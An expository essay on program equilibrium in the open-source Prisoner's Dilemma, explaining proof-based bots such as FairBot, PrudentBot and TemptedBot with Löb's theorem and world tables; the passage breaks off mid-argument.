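# Exploitation and cooperation among bots that act on proofs: temptation, sanity checks and search depth in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma

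## Two programs that read each other's code, and proof as a reason to cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives a version in which a player gets 3 (the temptation payoff) for defecting against a cooperator, 2 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. The one-shot game has no later round in which to reward or punish anybody, so the players can't use the usual remedy of building a reputation.

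In the open-source version, the players write programs that choose the moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input before choosing a move. The payoffs are the same and the programs still play only once, but a program's move can now depend on the program it faces, so its author can make cooperation conditional. R. Preston McAfee studied this setting in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz in the 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither author could earn more by changing only their own program.

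### Copies and simulations

All three found the same simple program. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. The comparison is possible because a program can contain a full description of its own text, using a standard trick called quining. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot. It never gets the sucker's payoff, since it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates. Two CliqueBots also form a program equilibrium. An author who faces CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because CliqueBot defects against every other program.

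Trivial differences between the programs break this. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough. So is a harmless rewording, where one author writes "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) notes that Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other. An author can add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to foresee every program worth cooperating with.

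Looser tests on the text are worse because they also lose the safety. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. The winner, as he remembers it, contained those words but defected anyway.

A more natural idea is for a program to respond to its opponent's behaviour instead of its text. The program runs its opponent, with its own source code as the opponent's input, and copies the resulting move. This works well enough against a program that always cooperates. Two programs of this kind ought to cooperate with each other, but neither ever returns an answer, because the first starts a run of the second, which starts a run of the first, and so on without end.

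A bot can escape this circle by searching for a proof that its opponent cooperates and acting on the result. It is often possible to prove what a program will output without running it, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding any particular pair. The method works because of a few facts about what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Its success is far from obvious, since a proof about the opponent has to deal with the opponent's own search for a proof about the bot.

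### What PA can prove about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Numbers can encode programs, their inputs and every step of their runs, so "program X cooperates when it reads the source code of Y" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a list mechanically, so a bot can search for a proof by going through all possible lists in order of length. Without a limit, the search would run forever when no proof exists, so a working bot has to stop at some maximum length, and the choice of that length matters. LaVictoire and colleagues first avoid this problem by giving their bots an oracle, an imaginary device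 that correctly answers whether a statement has a proof. They note that versions of the key theorems also exist for proofs of limited length.

PA is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Almost every mathematician believes that it is, but this is still an assumption, and the safety of every bot that acts on PA's proofs depends on it.

□P, read "box P", is the statement that PA proves P. Proofs are finite lists, and numbers can encode lists, so □P is itself a statement of arithmetic that PA can reason about. **Whenever PA proves P, it also proves □P**, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation step by step. Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* lists this as the first of the derivability conditions. PA can also prove the principle itself, □P → □□P, for any P.

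The same is not true of the absence of a proof. To show that P has no proof, one must rule out infinitely many candidates. Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0=1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove ¬□⊥, the statement that PA does not prove 0=1, if PA is consistent. The same limit applies to every other statement. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a system that fails to prove even one statement must be consistent. If PA could prove that any particular statement has no proof, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if PA is consistent.

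DefectBot defects against everybody, and PA easily proves that it does. But PA cannot prove that *there is no proof* that DefectBot cooperates, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent it would prove both. The difference between "the opponent defects" and "there is no proof that the opponent cooperates" decides a surprising number of matches.

Adding the missing statement as an axiom closes the gap. PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 together with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+n; PA+0 is PA itself. The argument about DefectBot works in PA+1. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof of the opposite would make PA inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out. Each system proves everything the lower ones prove and a little more.

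The last ingredient is Martin Löb's 1955 theorem that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

If PA is sound, the condition "if PA proves P, then P" is true for every P, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only when PA also proves P itself. To see why, suppose that PA proves □P → P, and add ¬P to PA as an axiom. The new system proves ¬P, so it proves that PA does not prove P. But if PA does not prove P, then adding ¬P to it causes no contradiction, so the new system has proved its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem applies to the new system as well as to PA, and it implies that a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Adding ¬P to PA therefore produces a contradiction, which means that PA proves P.

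Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem, and *Löb, Gödel and vice versa* presents Löb's as the more general of the two. Substituting ⊥ for P in Löb's theorem gives "if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥". Since □⊥ → ⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent, this means that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a falsehood.

### FairBot

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever source code they read. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. In a post also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire traces the idea to a 2010 post by Vladimir Slepnev on the discussion site LessWrong. FairBot's definition mentions FairBot itself, which the quining trick makes possible, as it did for CliqueBot.

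Barasz and colleagues call a bot *unexploitable* if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates with a program Y only if PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. PA is sound, so Y really does cooperate. This holds even if Y's code is long, obscure or full of misleading comments. If Y's behavior is hidden so well that FairBot finds no proof, FairBot defects.

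A bot can be perfectly safe and still useless, as DefectBot is. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though intuition doesn't settle the matter. If both cooperate, each has found a proof that the other cooperates, which is consistent. Mutual defection seems consistent too, since neither would have found such a proof. But neither bot has to wait for the other to get started. This is easiest to see with two programmers who have written FairBot independently, in different languages, so that the argument doesn't depend on the two programs being copies.

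Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues give a five-line argument.

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. This is only the definition of the two bots: if there is a proof that the first cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates, and the same the other way round. PA can read the source code as well as anyone.
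2. PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and". This joins the two halves of the first line: if both statements have proofs, both bots cooperate.
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" becomes a proof of A with one more step, and a proof of B likewise.
4. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Chain the third line to the second.
5. PA proves A ∧ B. The fourth line has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P, so Löb's theorem applies.

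The fifth line shows that there is a proof that both bots cooperate. Each bot's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and get 2 points each, even if neither programmer has heard of the other.

The same reasoning does not establish mutual defection because PA cannot prove that if PA proves the second bot defects, then the first bot defects. The first FairBot defects only when *no* proof of the second one's cooperation exists, and a proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire attributes the asymmetry to the fact that both programs search for proofs of cooperation, so a proof about one leads to a proof about the other, while no such chain links their defections.

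The result is much more robust than CliqueBot's handshake. Barasz and colleagues show that the two bots can use different proof systems, provided that both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and that the common system is strong enough to carry out the five lines. The two systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that searches in PA+1, although the first bot has lost the guarantee that soundness gave.

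Different starting ideas also tend to lead to the same bot. James Payor proposed a bot that cooperates if PA proves the statement "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates." *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's, although it sounds more generous because it lets the bot assume a proof of its own cooperation. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it also proves the weaker conditional statement. Conversely, if Payor's bot cooperates, PA has a proof of the conditional statement. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it can prove that the bot provably cooperates. Together with the conditional statement, this gives a proof that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's condition.

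### Settling a match by hand

Finding a new proof like this one for every pair of bots would be slow, and a wrong guess about the outcome could waste an afternoon. Instead, one can fill in a table and read off the answer, a mechanical method that *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares to the truth tables of elementary logic. Logicians call the underlying structure a Kripke frame. For bots of this kind, a single row of numbered worlds is enough, and we can call the result a "world table".

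The columns are world 0, world 1, world 2 and so on. In each world, we work out each bot's move from its definition. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual, and □P holds at a world if P holds at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so □P holds there for every P, even ⊥. We fill in the columns from left to right, since each depends only on those before it. Eventually the entries stop changing, and each bot's final value is its actual move.

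When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot's row is D at every world. FairBot cooperates at a world exactly when "□(DefectBot cooperates)" holds there. Every boxed statement holds at world 0, so FairBot's first entry is C. At world 1 the boxed statement fails because DefectBot defected at world 0, so the entry is D. The statement fails at every later world for the same reason. FairBot's row is therefore C, D, D, D and so on, and FairBot defects.

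For two FairBots, both entries at world 0 are C, again because every boxed statement holds there. At each later world, a FairBot cooperates if the other cooperated at all earlier worlds, so both entries are C at world 1, then at world 2, and so on.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| DefectBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
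| First FairBot against second FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| Second FairBot against first FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple argument that the entries must settle. A boxed statement □P holds at world 0 and can change value at most once going up the table, because if P fails at some world, □P fails at every world above it. A bot's definition contains only finitely many boxed statements, so its move can change only finitely many times.

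World 0 stands for the case in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. World 1 stands for the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, world 2 for the case in which PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. If PA is sound, every system in the tower is consistent, so the actual situation lies beyond all the numbered worlds. The value that persists from some world onwards is therefore the true one. The early columns still belong in the table because PA cannot rule those worlds out, and a bot that searches for proofs in PA finds only conclusions that hold in them too.

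The table therefore also shows which system can prove the outcome. PA proves a statement about such a match if the statement holds at every world, and PA+n proves it if it holds from world n onwards. PA proves that two FairBots cooperate. FairBot's defection against DefectBot holds only from world 1 onwards, so PA+1 proves it and PA does not. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, its author admits being surprised that such a simple match needed a consistency assumption.

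The odd early entries can last longer than one column. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant with two boxes instead of one, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that *PA proves* that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable (by applying soundness twice), and it cooperates with itself. Its row against DefectBot is C at worlds 0 and 1 and D from world 2 on. It still cooperates at world 1 because the inner box holds at world 0. It makes the same actual moves as FairBot against DefectBot and against itself. But proving that it defects against DefectBot takes PA+2, so another bot that checks this in PA+1 will fail to find the proof.

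The method works for what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent is a bot defined only by what is provable about its opponent's moves, whether against the bot itself or against certain simpler modal agents. In its definition, every mention of a move must be inside a box. A modal agent's *rank* measures how much it considers the opponent's play against third parties. A bot of rank 0 considers at most how the opponent plays against the bot itself. FairBot has rank 0, as do CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore the opponent's play entirely. A bot of rank 1 may also consider how the opponent plays against bots of rank 0. PrudentBot, the best-known successor to FairBot, does this.

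Two modal agents' moves against each other depend only on their defining formulas, not on programming language, layout or variable names. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats a reworded copy of itself differently from an exact one. Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to work out matches between modal agents. According to Arbital, such calculations take only polynomial time, which means that the work grows moderately with the size of the definitions. The definition of "unexploitable" covers *all* opponents, including those that compare text, so a bot that is never exploited in any table of matches between modal agents may still be exploited by a bot outside the class, though FairBot's safety does not depend on such tables.

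### What the bot has to do

FairBot plays C against CooperateBot at every world. It gets 2 but could have had 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot always cooperates. Arbital's *Modal combat* sets out conditions for an ideal competitor that FairBot only partly meets, and these are reasonable goals for a designer.

- **Never take the sucker's payoff.** The bot must be unexploitable, against opponents of every kind.
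- **Take the temptation payoff where it is free.** If the opponent cooperates whatever the bot does, the bot should defect and collect 3.
- **Cooperate with those who cooperate conditionally.** If the opponent's cooperation depends on what it can establish about the bot, the bot should let it establish the right thing, and both should get 2.

DefectBot meets the first two demands but gets only 1 from every FairBot it plays. FairBot meets the first demand, and meets the third by cooperating with other FairBots, but it misses every free gain. The second and third demands conflict because CooperateBot and FairBot both provably cooperate with FairBot, and a bot can't tell from a proof of that cooperation which of the two it is playing. Defecting against CooperateBot raises the bot's payoff from 2 to 3, but if it also defects against FairBot, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too,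 which lowers the bot's payoff from 2 to 1.

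## Adding a check that catches unconditional cooperators

FairBot scores 2 against CooperateBot, while DefectBot scores 3. Designers of these bots disagree about whether FairBot's lower score is a fault. If it isn't, there is no reason to add anything to FairBot's single search.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

LaVictoire and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, that perhaps a bot *should* cooperate even with a program that trusts it blindly, as FairBot does. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* takes this side, saying that FairBot has earned its name because it "plays fair" with CooperateBot when it could have played to win.

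LaVictoire and colleagues answer that it is too easy to picture CooperateBot as a trusting person. Their example, which also appears in the longer paper by Barasz and colleagues, is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. She would rather stay at home and spare her friends. The virus also has a "choice" in a loose sense, since it could mutate and make her ill enough to need hospital care, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses hardly ever do this. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma between her and a virus that always cooperates. Cooperating in return would mean infecting her friends to repay the virus for not making her sicker, which few people would feel obliged to do.

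The example is facetious, as its inventors admit, but its point is general. Nothing in the world is labeled as an agent, and almost anything can act as CooperateBot in a suitably chosen dilemma. In his LessWrong post announcing Barasz and colleagues' paper, LaVictoire applies this to any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict what you will do, and says he doesn't want a bot to make concessions to rocks merely because they haven't fallen on it.

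Barasz and colleagues allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it would be a conditional cooperator, and negotiating with it might make sense. If the patient cared for viruses about as much as for her friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second exception answers most of the fairness objection. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 are supposed to include everything the bot's author cares about, including the opponent's welfare. An author who would regret leaving CooperateBot with 0 doesn't value that outcome at 3, and should write down different numbers before choosing a bot.

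Barasz and colleagues also quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who in 1987 considered players that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game. Binmore thought a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently from itself. A player that can't is like the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. He concluded that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Unconditional cooperation is bad play because it earns 0 against DefectBot. Binmore's support is only partial, though, because he also rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

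A commenter on LaVictoire's post gives a different reason, based on populations. Suppose that bots play each other repeatedly in random pairs and that higher scorers leave more copies. In a population of FairBots, a stray CooperateBot gets 2 from everyone, just as the FairBots do, so CooperateBots can multiply by chance. DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, so once CooperateBots are more than half of the population, a newly arrived DefectBot averages more than 2 and spreads. If the population instead consists of bots that exploit CooperateBot, a stray CooperateBot gets 0 and can't gain a foothold. The commenter doubts that this protection lasts, since FairBots can multiply by chance among the exploiting bots, and CooperateBots can then multiply too.

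With the payoffs as given, then, FairBot does make a mistake against CooperateBot. The harder problem is to correct it without losing FairBot's cooperation.

### PrudentBot

CooperateBot and FairBot behave differently towards DefectBot: CooperateBot cooperates with it and FairBot does not. PrudentBot uses this difference. It keeps FairBot's search and adds a sanity check, a second proof search that must also succeed before the bot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

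- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

If either search fails, PrudentBot defects. The group didn't find this rule at once. LaVictoire recalls that an earlier bot, Masquerade, did almost everything they wanted but could not get the original FairBot to cooperate, and that they found nothing better until two of them had written the program that determines the outcome of matches.

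To write the rule as a formula, let X(Y) stand for "X cooperates with Y", and shorten PrudentBot to PB and DefectBot to DB:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The first box is FairBot's condition. The second box expresses a proof in PA+1, although □ refers only to PA. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. A statement is therefore provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it.

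The formula also gives the rule for filling in world tables. Every boxed statement holds at world 0, including □⊥, so the condition "if PA is consistent" is false there. X's action against DefectBot at world 0 therefore doesn't affect the second search. At any world n, PrudentBot cooperates if X cooperates with PrudentBot at every world below n and defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 to n−1. The second condition holds automatically at worlds 0 and 1, because that range is empty.

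Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The second search can only turn cooperation into defection, so adding it cannot make the bot exploitable.

**PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.** The first search succeeds, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The second search looks for a proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is false, and PA+1 proves no false statements if PA is sound, so the search fails. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3.

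| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot against DefectBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| CooperateBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

PrudentBot's entry changes to D at world 2 because that is the first world where CooperateBot's cooperation with DefectBot at world 1 counts against it. The entries are D from then on, so PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects, but PA+1 does not. Knowing that a search in PA+1 fails requires knowing that PA+1 is consistent.

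**It cooperates with FairBot.** PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the second search succeeds. PA can check the proof that this search finds, and therefore proves that the second half of PrudentBot's condition holds. That half then drops out of the formula, which leaves two statements that PA proves, with FB for FairBot:

PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB)

FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB)

These statements have the same form as those about two FairBots, so the five-line argument from Löb's theorem applies without change, and PA proves that both cooperate.

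| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |

The C at the start of the first row would have blocked cooperation if PrudentBot's second search took world 0 into account.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives this pair as an example of a *strong Nash equilibrium*. Neither bot's author can gain by submitting a different program, because no opponent can score more than 2 against an unexploitable bot. If both authors changed programs together, they could not raise one score without lowering the other, because the only payoff above 2 is the 3 for defecting against a cooperator, who then gets 0.

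**PrudentBot cooperates with itself.** The second search now has to find a proof that the other PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. It succeeds because PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot defects without such a proof. The second half of the condition is therefore met for both bots, so each cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate.

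| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| First PrudentBot against second PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| Second PrudentBot against first PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |

These results make up Theorem 3.2 of Barasz and colleagues. Like two FairBots, two PrudentBots will cooperate even if they were written independently and in different languages.

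PrudentBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, but also against any opponent whose defection against DefectBot PA+1 cannot prove. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one participant objects to this kind of default. He argues that a bot that means to take advantage of a rock should make sure its opponent is one, because a bot with too little time to think will wrongly conclude that it can get away with defecting. Such mistakes never leave PrudentBot with the sucker's payoff, but they can reduce its payoff from a possible 2 to 1.

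### Why the check on DefectBot needs PA+1

It would be simpler to use PA for both searches. Call the resulting program the PA-only bot, or V:

V(X) ↔ □X(V) ∧ □¬X(DB)

It differs from PrudentBot only in that the second box has lost the condition "if PA is consistent". This is enough to ruin it.

When the PA-only bot plays FairBot, both defect and get 1. To cooperate, the PA-only bot needs a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but proving it requires the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. The PA-only bot's second search therefore fails, and it defects. Since PA is sound, it can't prove that the PA-only bot cooperates, so FairBot finds no such proof and defects too.

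The same thing happens when the PA-only bot meets a copy of itself. The copy defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none, but PA can't prove that it will find none. Each bot therefore fails to verify that the other passes the test, although both would pass it.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
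| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PA-only bot against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PA-only bot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PA-only bot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PA-only bot against its own copy | C | D | D | D | D |

All the damage comes from world 0, where FairBot and the PA-only bot both cooperate with DefectBot. A search in PA has to account for that world.

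No modal agent will fare better. A comment under LaVictoire's post explains that **a modal agent that provably cooperates with one opponent, in PA, cannot provably defect against another in PA**. A modal agent's definition refers to its opponent only inside boxes, so at world 0, where every boxed statement holds, it makes the same move against every opponent. If that move is C, PA can't prove that the agent defects against anyone, and if it is D, PA can't prove that it cooperates with anyone. The PA-only bot cooperates only if PA proves both that its opponent cooperates with one bot and that it defects against another. It therefore never cooperates with a modal agent and can't get the 2 for mutual cooperation from one.

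Moving *both* searches up to PA+1 doesn't solve the problem either. The resulting bot cooperates with FairBot, whose defection against DefectBot is provable in PA+1, but it still defects against its own copy. The copy now defects against DefectBot because a search in PA+1 fails, and proving that failure takes PA+2. Barasz and colleagues therefore require the check on DefectBot to use a stronger system than the search for cooperation. They note that a gap of more than one step would also work and would let more cooperators pass the check.

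Using the stronger system, PA+1, requires no extra trust. It adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which anyone who relies on FairBot already accepts by assuming that PA is sound.

### Why the bot has to ask about a third party

The choice of DefectBot as the test still looks arbitrary, because PrudentBot's decision against X depends on how X would play against DefectBot, a match that nobody is playing. Another commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls this part of the definition "a little hacked". He says one really wants to know whether the opponent would defect against *you* if you defected against it. A bot that checked only this would have rank 0, since its decision would depend only on how its opponent plays against the bot itself.

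Barasz and colleagues prove that no such bot can do the job. Their Theorem 4.10 concerns any modal agent X of rank 0:

**If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.**

The proof relies on how little a rank-0 agent X can learn about its opponent. X's move is the value of a fixed formula φ applied to the statement "the opponent cooperates with X", and only that statement varies from opponent to opponent.

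1. For CooperateBot, that statement is provable in PA. PA can therefore replace it by ⊤, a statement that is trivially true, so PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if φ(⊤) holds.
2. For FairBot, the statement is "FairBot cooperates with X", which by FairBot's definition is equivalent to □X(FB), "PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot".
3. By assumption, PA does prove that X cooperates with FairBot. Whenever PA proves something it also proves that it proves it, so PA proves □X(FB).
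4. The statement about FairBot is therefore provable too, and PA can replace it by ⊤ as well. So PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot if and only if φ(⊤) holds.
5. Both moves are equivalent to φ(⊤), so they are equivalent to each other. PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and hence that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

If X cooperates with FairBot at every world in a world table, FairBot's row against X is C, C, C and so on, the same as CooperateBot's. A rank-0 agent bases its moves only on this row, so it must treat the two opponents alike.

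The theorem requires a PA proof that the rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when it finds such a proof, so a bot that cooperates without one gets the sucker's payoff. The theorem therefore covers every case in which a rank-0 agent and FairBot cooperate with each other. A modal agent that defects against CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third bot, though the theorem doesn't require that bot to be DefectBot.

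Several people have tried to manage without a third party, but their bots fail in some cases. A commenter on LaVictoire's post proposed a bot, here called the matching bot, that defects if PA proves a contradiction. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA proves that its own move will match its opponent's, and defects if PA doesn't. This definition also mentions the bot's own move, but Barasz and colleagues show that such references can always be eliminated, so the bot counts as rank 0.

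| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bot against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| Matching bot against its own copy | D | C | C | C | C |
| Matching bot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against matching bot | C | D | D | D | D |

The matching bot is unexploitable, since it cooperates only when PA proves that the two moves are the same. It scores 3 against CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy, but it scores only 1 against FairBot. The clause about contradictions makes it defect at world 0, so PA can never prove that it cooperates with anyone, and FairBot cooperates only if it finds such a proof.

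When another commenter pointed out the theorem, the bot's inventor suggested that FairBot might be at fault. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would prove everything and cooperate with everybody, which would make it a CooperateBot, and defecting against it would be right. FairBot can't rule this case out, and it defects against the matching bot because of what that bot would do in it. On this view FairBot is the unfair one, since it punishes a bot for exploiting inconsistent FairBots. A reply called this an interesting take but held to the intuition that a good decision theory should reach mutual cooperation with FairBot.

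The inventor's diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't help a designer much. If PA is consistent, the bot will never meet an inconsistent FairBot, so a policy of defecting against one gains nothing, and against real FairBots the bot scores 1 when it could have scored 2.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* makes another attempt in its comments, with a bot that cooperates if PA proves two statements about its opponent: if there is a proof that the bot cooperates, the opponent cooperates, and if there is a proof that the bot defects, the opponent defects. This comes close to the question that the third-party test was supposed to stand in for. But FairBot is again a problem. At world 0 everything has a "proof", including that the bot defects, and FairBot cooperates anyway. The second statement fails there, so PA can't prove it, and the two bots defect against each other. The comment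 treats this as a hint of why PrudentBot checks something in PA+1.

If the second statement needs a proof only in PA+1, as in PrudentBot's remedy, the bot cooperates with FairBot again. But the new bot cooperates at world 0, so "there is a proof that the bot defects" is false at every later world, and the second statement holds there whatever the opponent does. CooperateBot therefore passes the test too, and the bot again cooperates with it, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting.

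## Why a bot defects against an opponent that offers it a free gain

PrudentBot decides how to treat its opponent by working out how that opponent would play against DefectBot. The post *Yet More Modal Combat* objects to this and proposes a bot that considers only the match it is playing. If real computers played the game, an opponent that found DefectBot's code where PrudentBot's should have been might conclude that something very odd had happened, and that investigating it mattered far more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its move against DefectBot would then be a poor guide to its move against PrudentBot.

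A commenter replies that the formal model contains nothing of the kind. PrudentBot's condition concerns what the opponent's program does when it reads DefectBot's code, and doesn't involve supposing that the current match has changed. The commenter is right about modal agents, because their moves follow from their formulas and they have no surroundings in which to notice an anomaly. The worry could still apply to richer programs, and either way, a bot that didn't need to refer to a third program such as DefectBot would be simpler.

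### TemptedBot

The proposed bot uses a weak proof system and a strong one, and takes three steps:

1. If the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
2. Otherwise, if the strong system proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Another commenter suggested the name TemptedBot, because the bot tries to get the temptation payoff. The post gives PA and PA+1 as an example of the two systems, and both searches have unlimited length. The hope is that PA can prove cooperation only for opponents like CooperateBot, whose cooperation is obvious, and that proving it for more careful opponents requires PA+1.

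With T for TemptedBot, the definition is

T(X) ↔ ¬□X(T) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(T))

In a world table, the first half requires that the opponent defected at some lower world, and the second half requires that it cooperated at every lower world except possibly world 0. TemptedBot therefore cooperates at a world exactly when the opponent defected at world 0 and cooperated at every world in between. At world 0, TemptedBot always defects.

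TemptedBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA+1 is sound if PA is. The post assumes that none of the proof systems ever proves a false statement. According to the post, this is probably a stronger assumption than the bot needs. A commenter thinks it would be enough for the systems to be right about a limited class of statements, which includes everything one can build from "there is a proof of P" with "and", "or" and "not". For FairBot, *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly assumes only that PA proves nothing false about what the programs output.

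| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TemptedBot against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| TemptedBot against DefectBot | D | C | D | D | D |
| TemptedBot against its own copy | D | C | C | C | C |

TemptedBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, 1 from DefectBot and 2 from its own copy, exactly as PrudentBot does.

The last row has the same values, false at world 0 and true everywhere else, that Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* finds for the Gödel sentence, which states that it is not provable in PA. Arbital concludes that the Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so the statement that two TemptedBots cooperate is too. PA can't prove this statement, so neither bot defects at step 1, but PA+1 can, so both cooperate at step 2.

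### What goes wrong against FairBot

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TemptedBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against TemptedBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| TemptedBot against PrudentBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against TemptedBot | C | D | D | D | D |

Both sides get 1 in each match. PrudentBot gets 2 against FairBot and against other PrudentBots, so TemptedBot's simplicity loses it the cooperation of the two most important partners it could have.

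The commenter who named TemptedBot pointed out its result against FairBot. The explanation given there is that FairBot can't prove that TemptedBot gets past step 1, so it can't prove that TemptedBot cooperates. Similarly, a commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* who had tried a bot with the same order of steps says that other agents, and even the bot itself, can't easily rule out that the bot will discover some clever reason to defect.

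This is correct as far as it goes, but it makes the problem sound like a weakness in FairBot's proof system, which a stronger system might cure. The trouble is deeper. If FairBot cooperated, TemptedBot really would defect:

1. Suppose that FairBot cooperates with TemptedBot. It does this only after finding a proof that TemptedBot cooperates.
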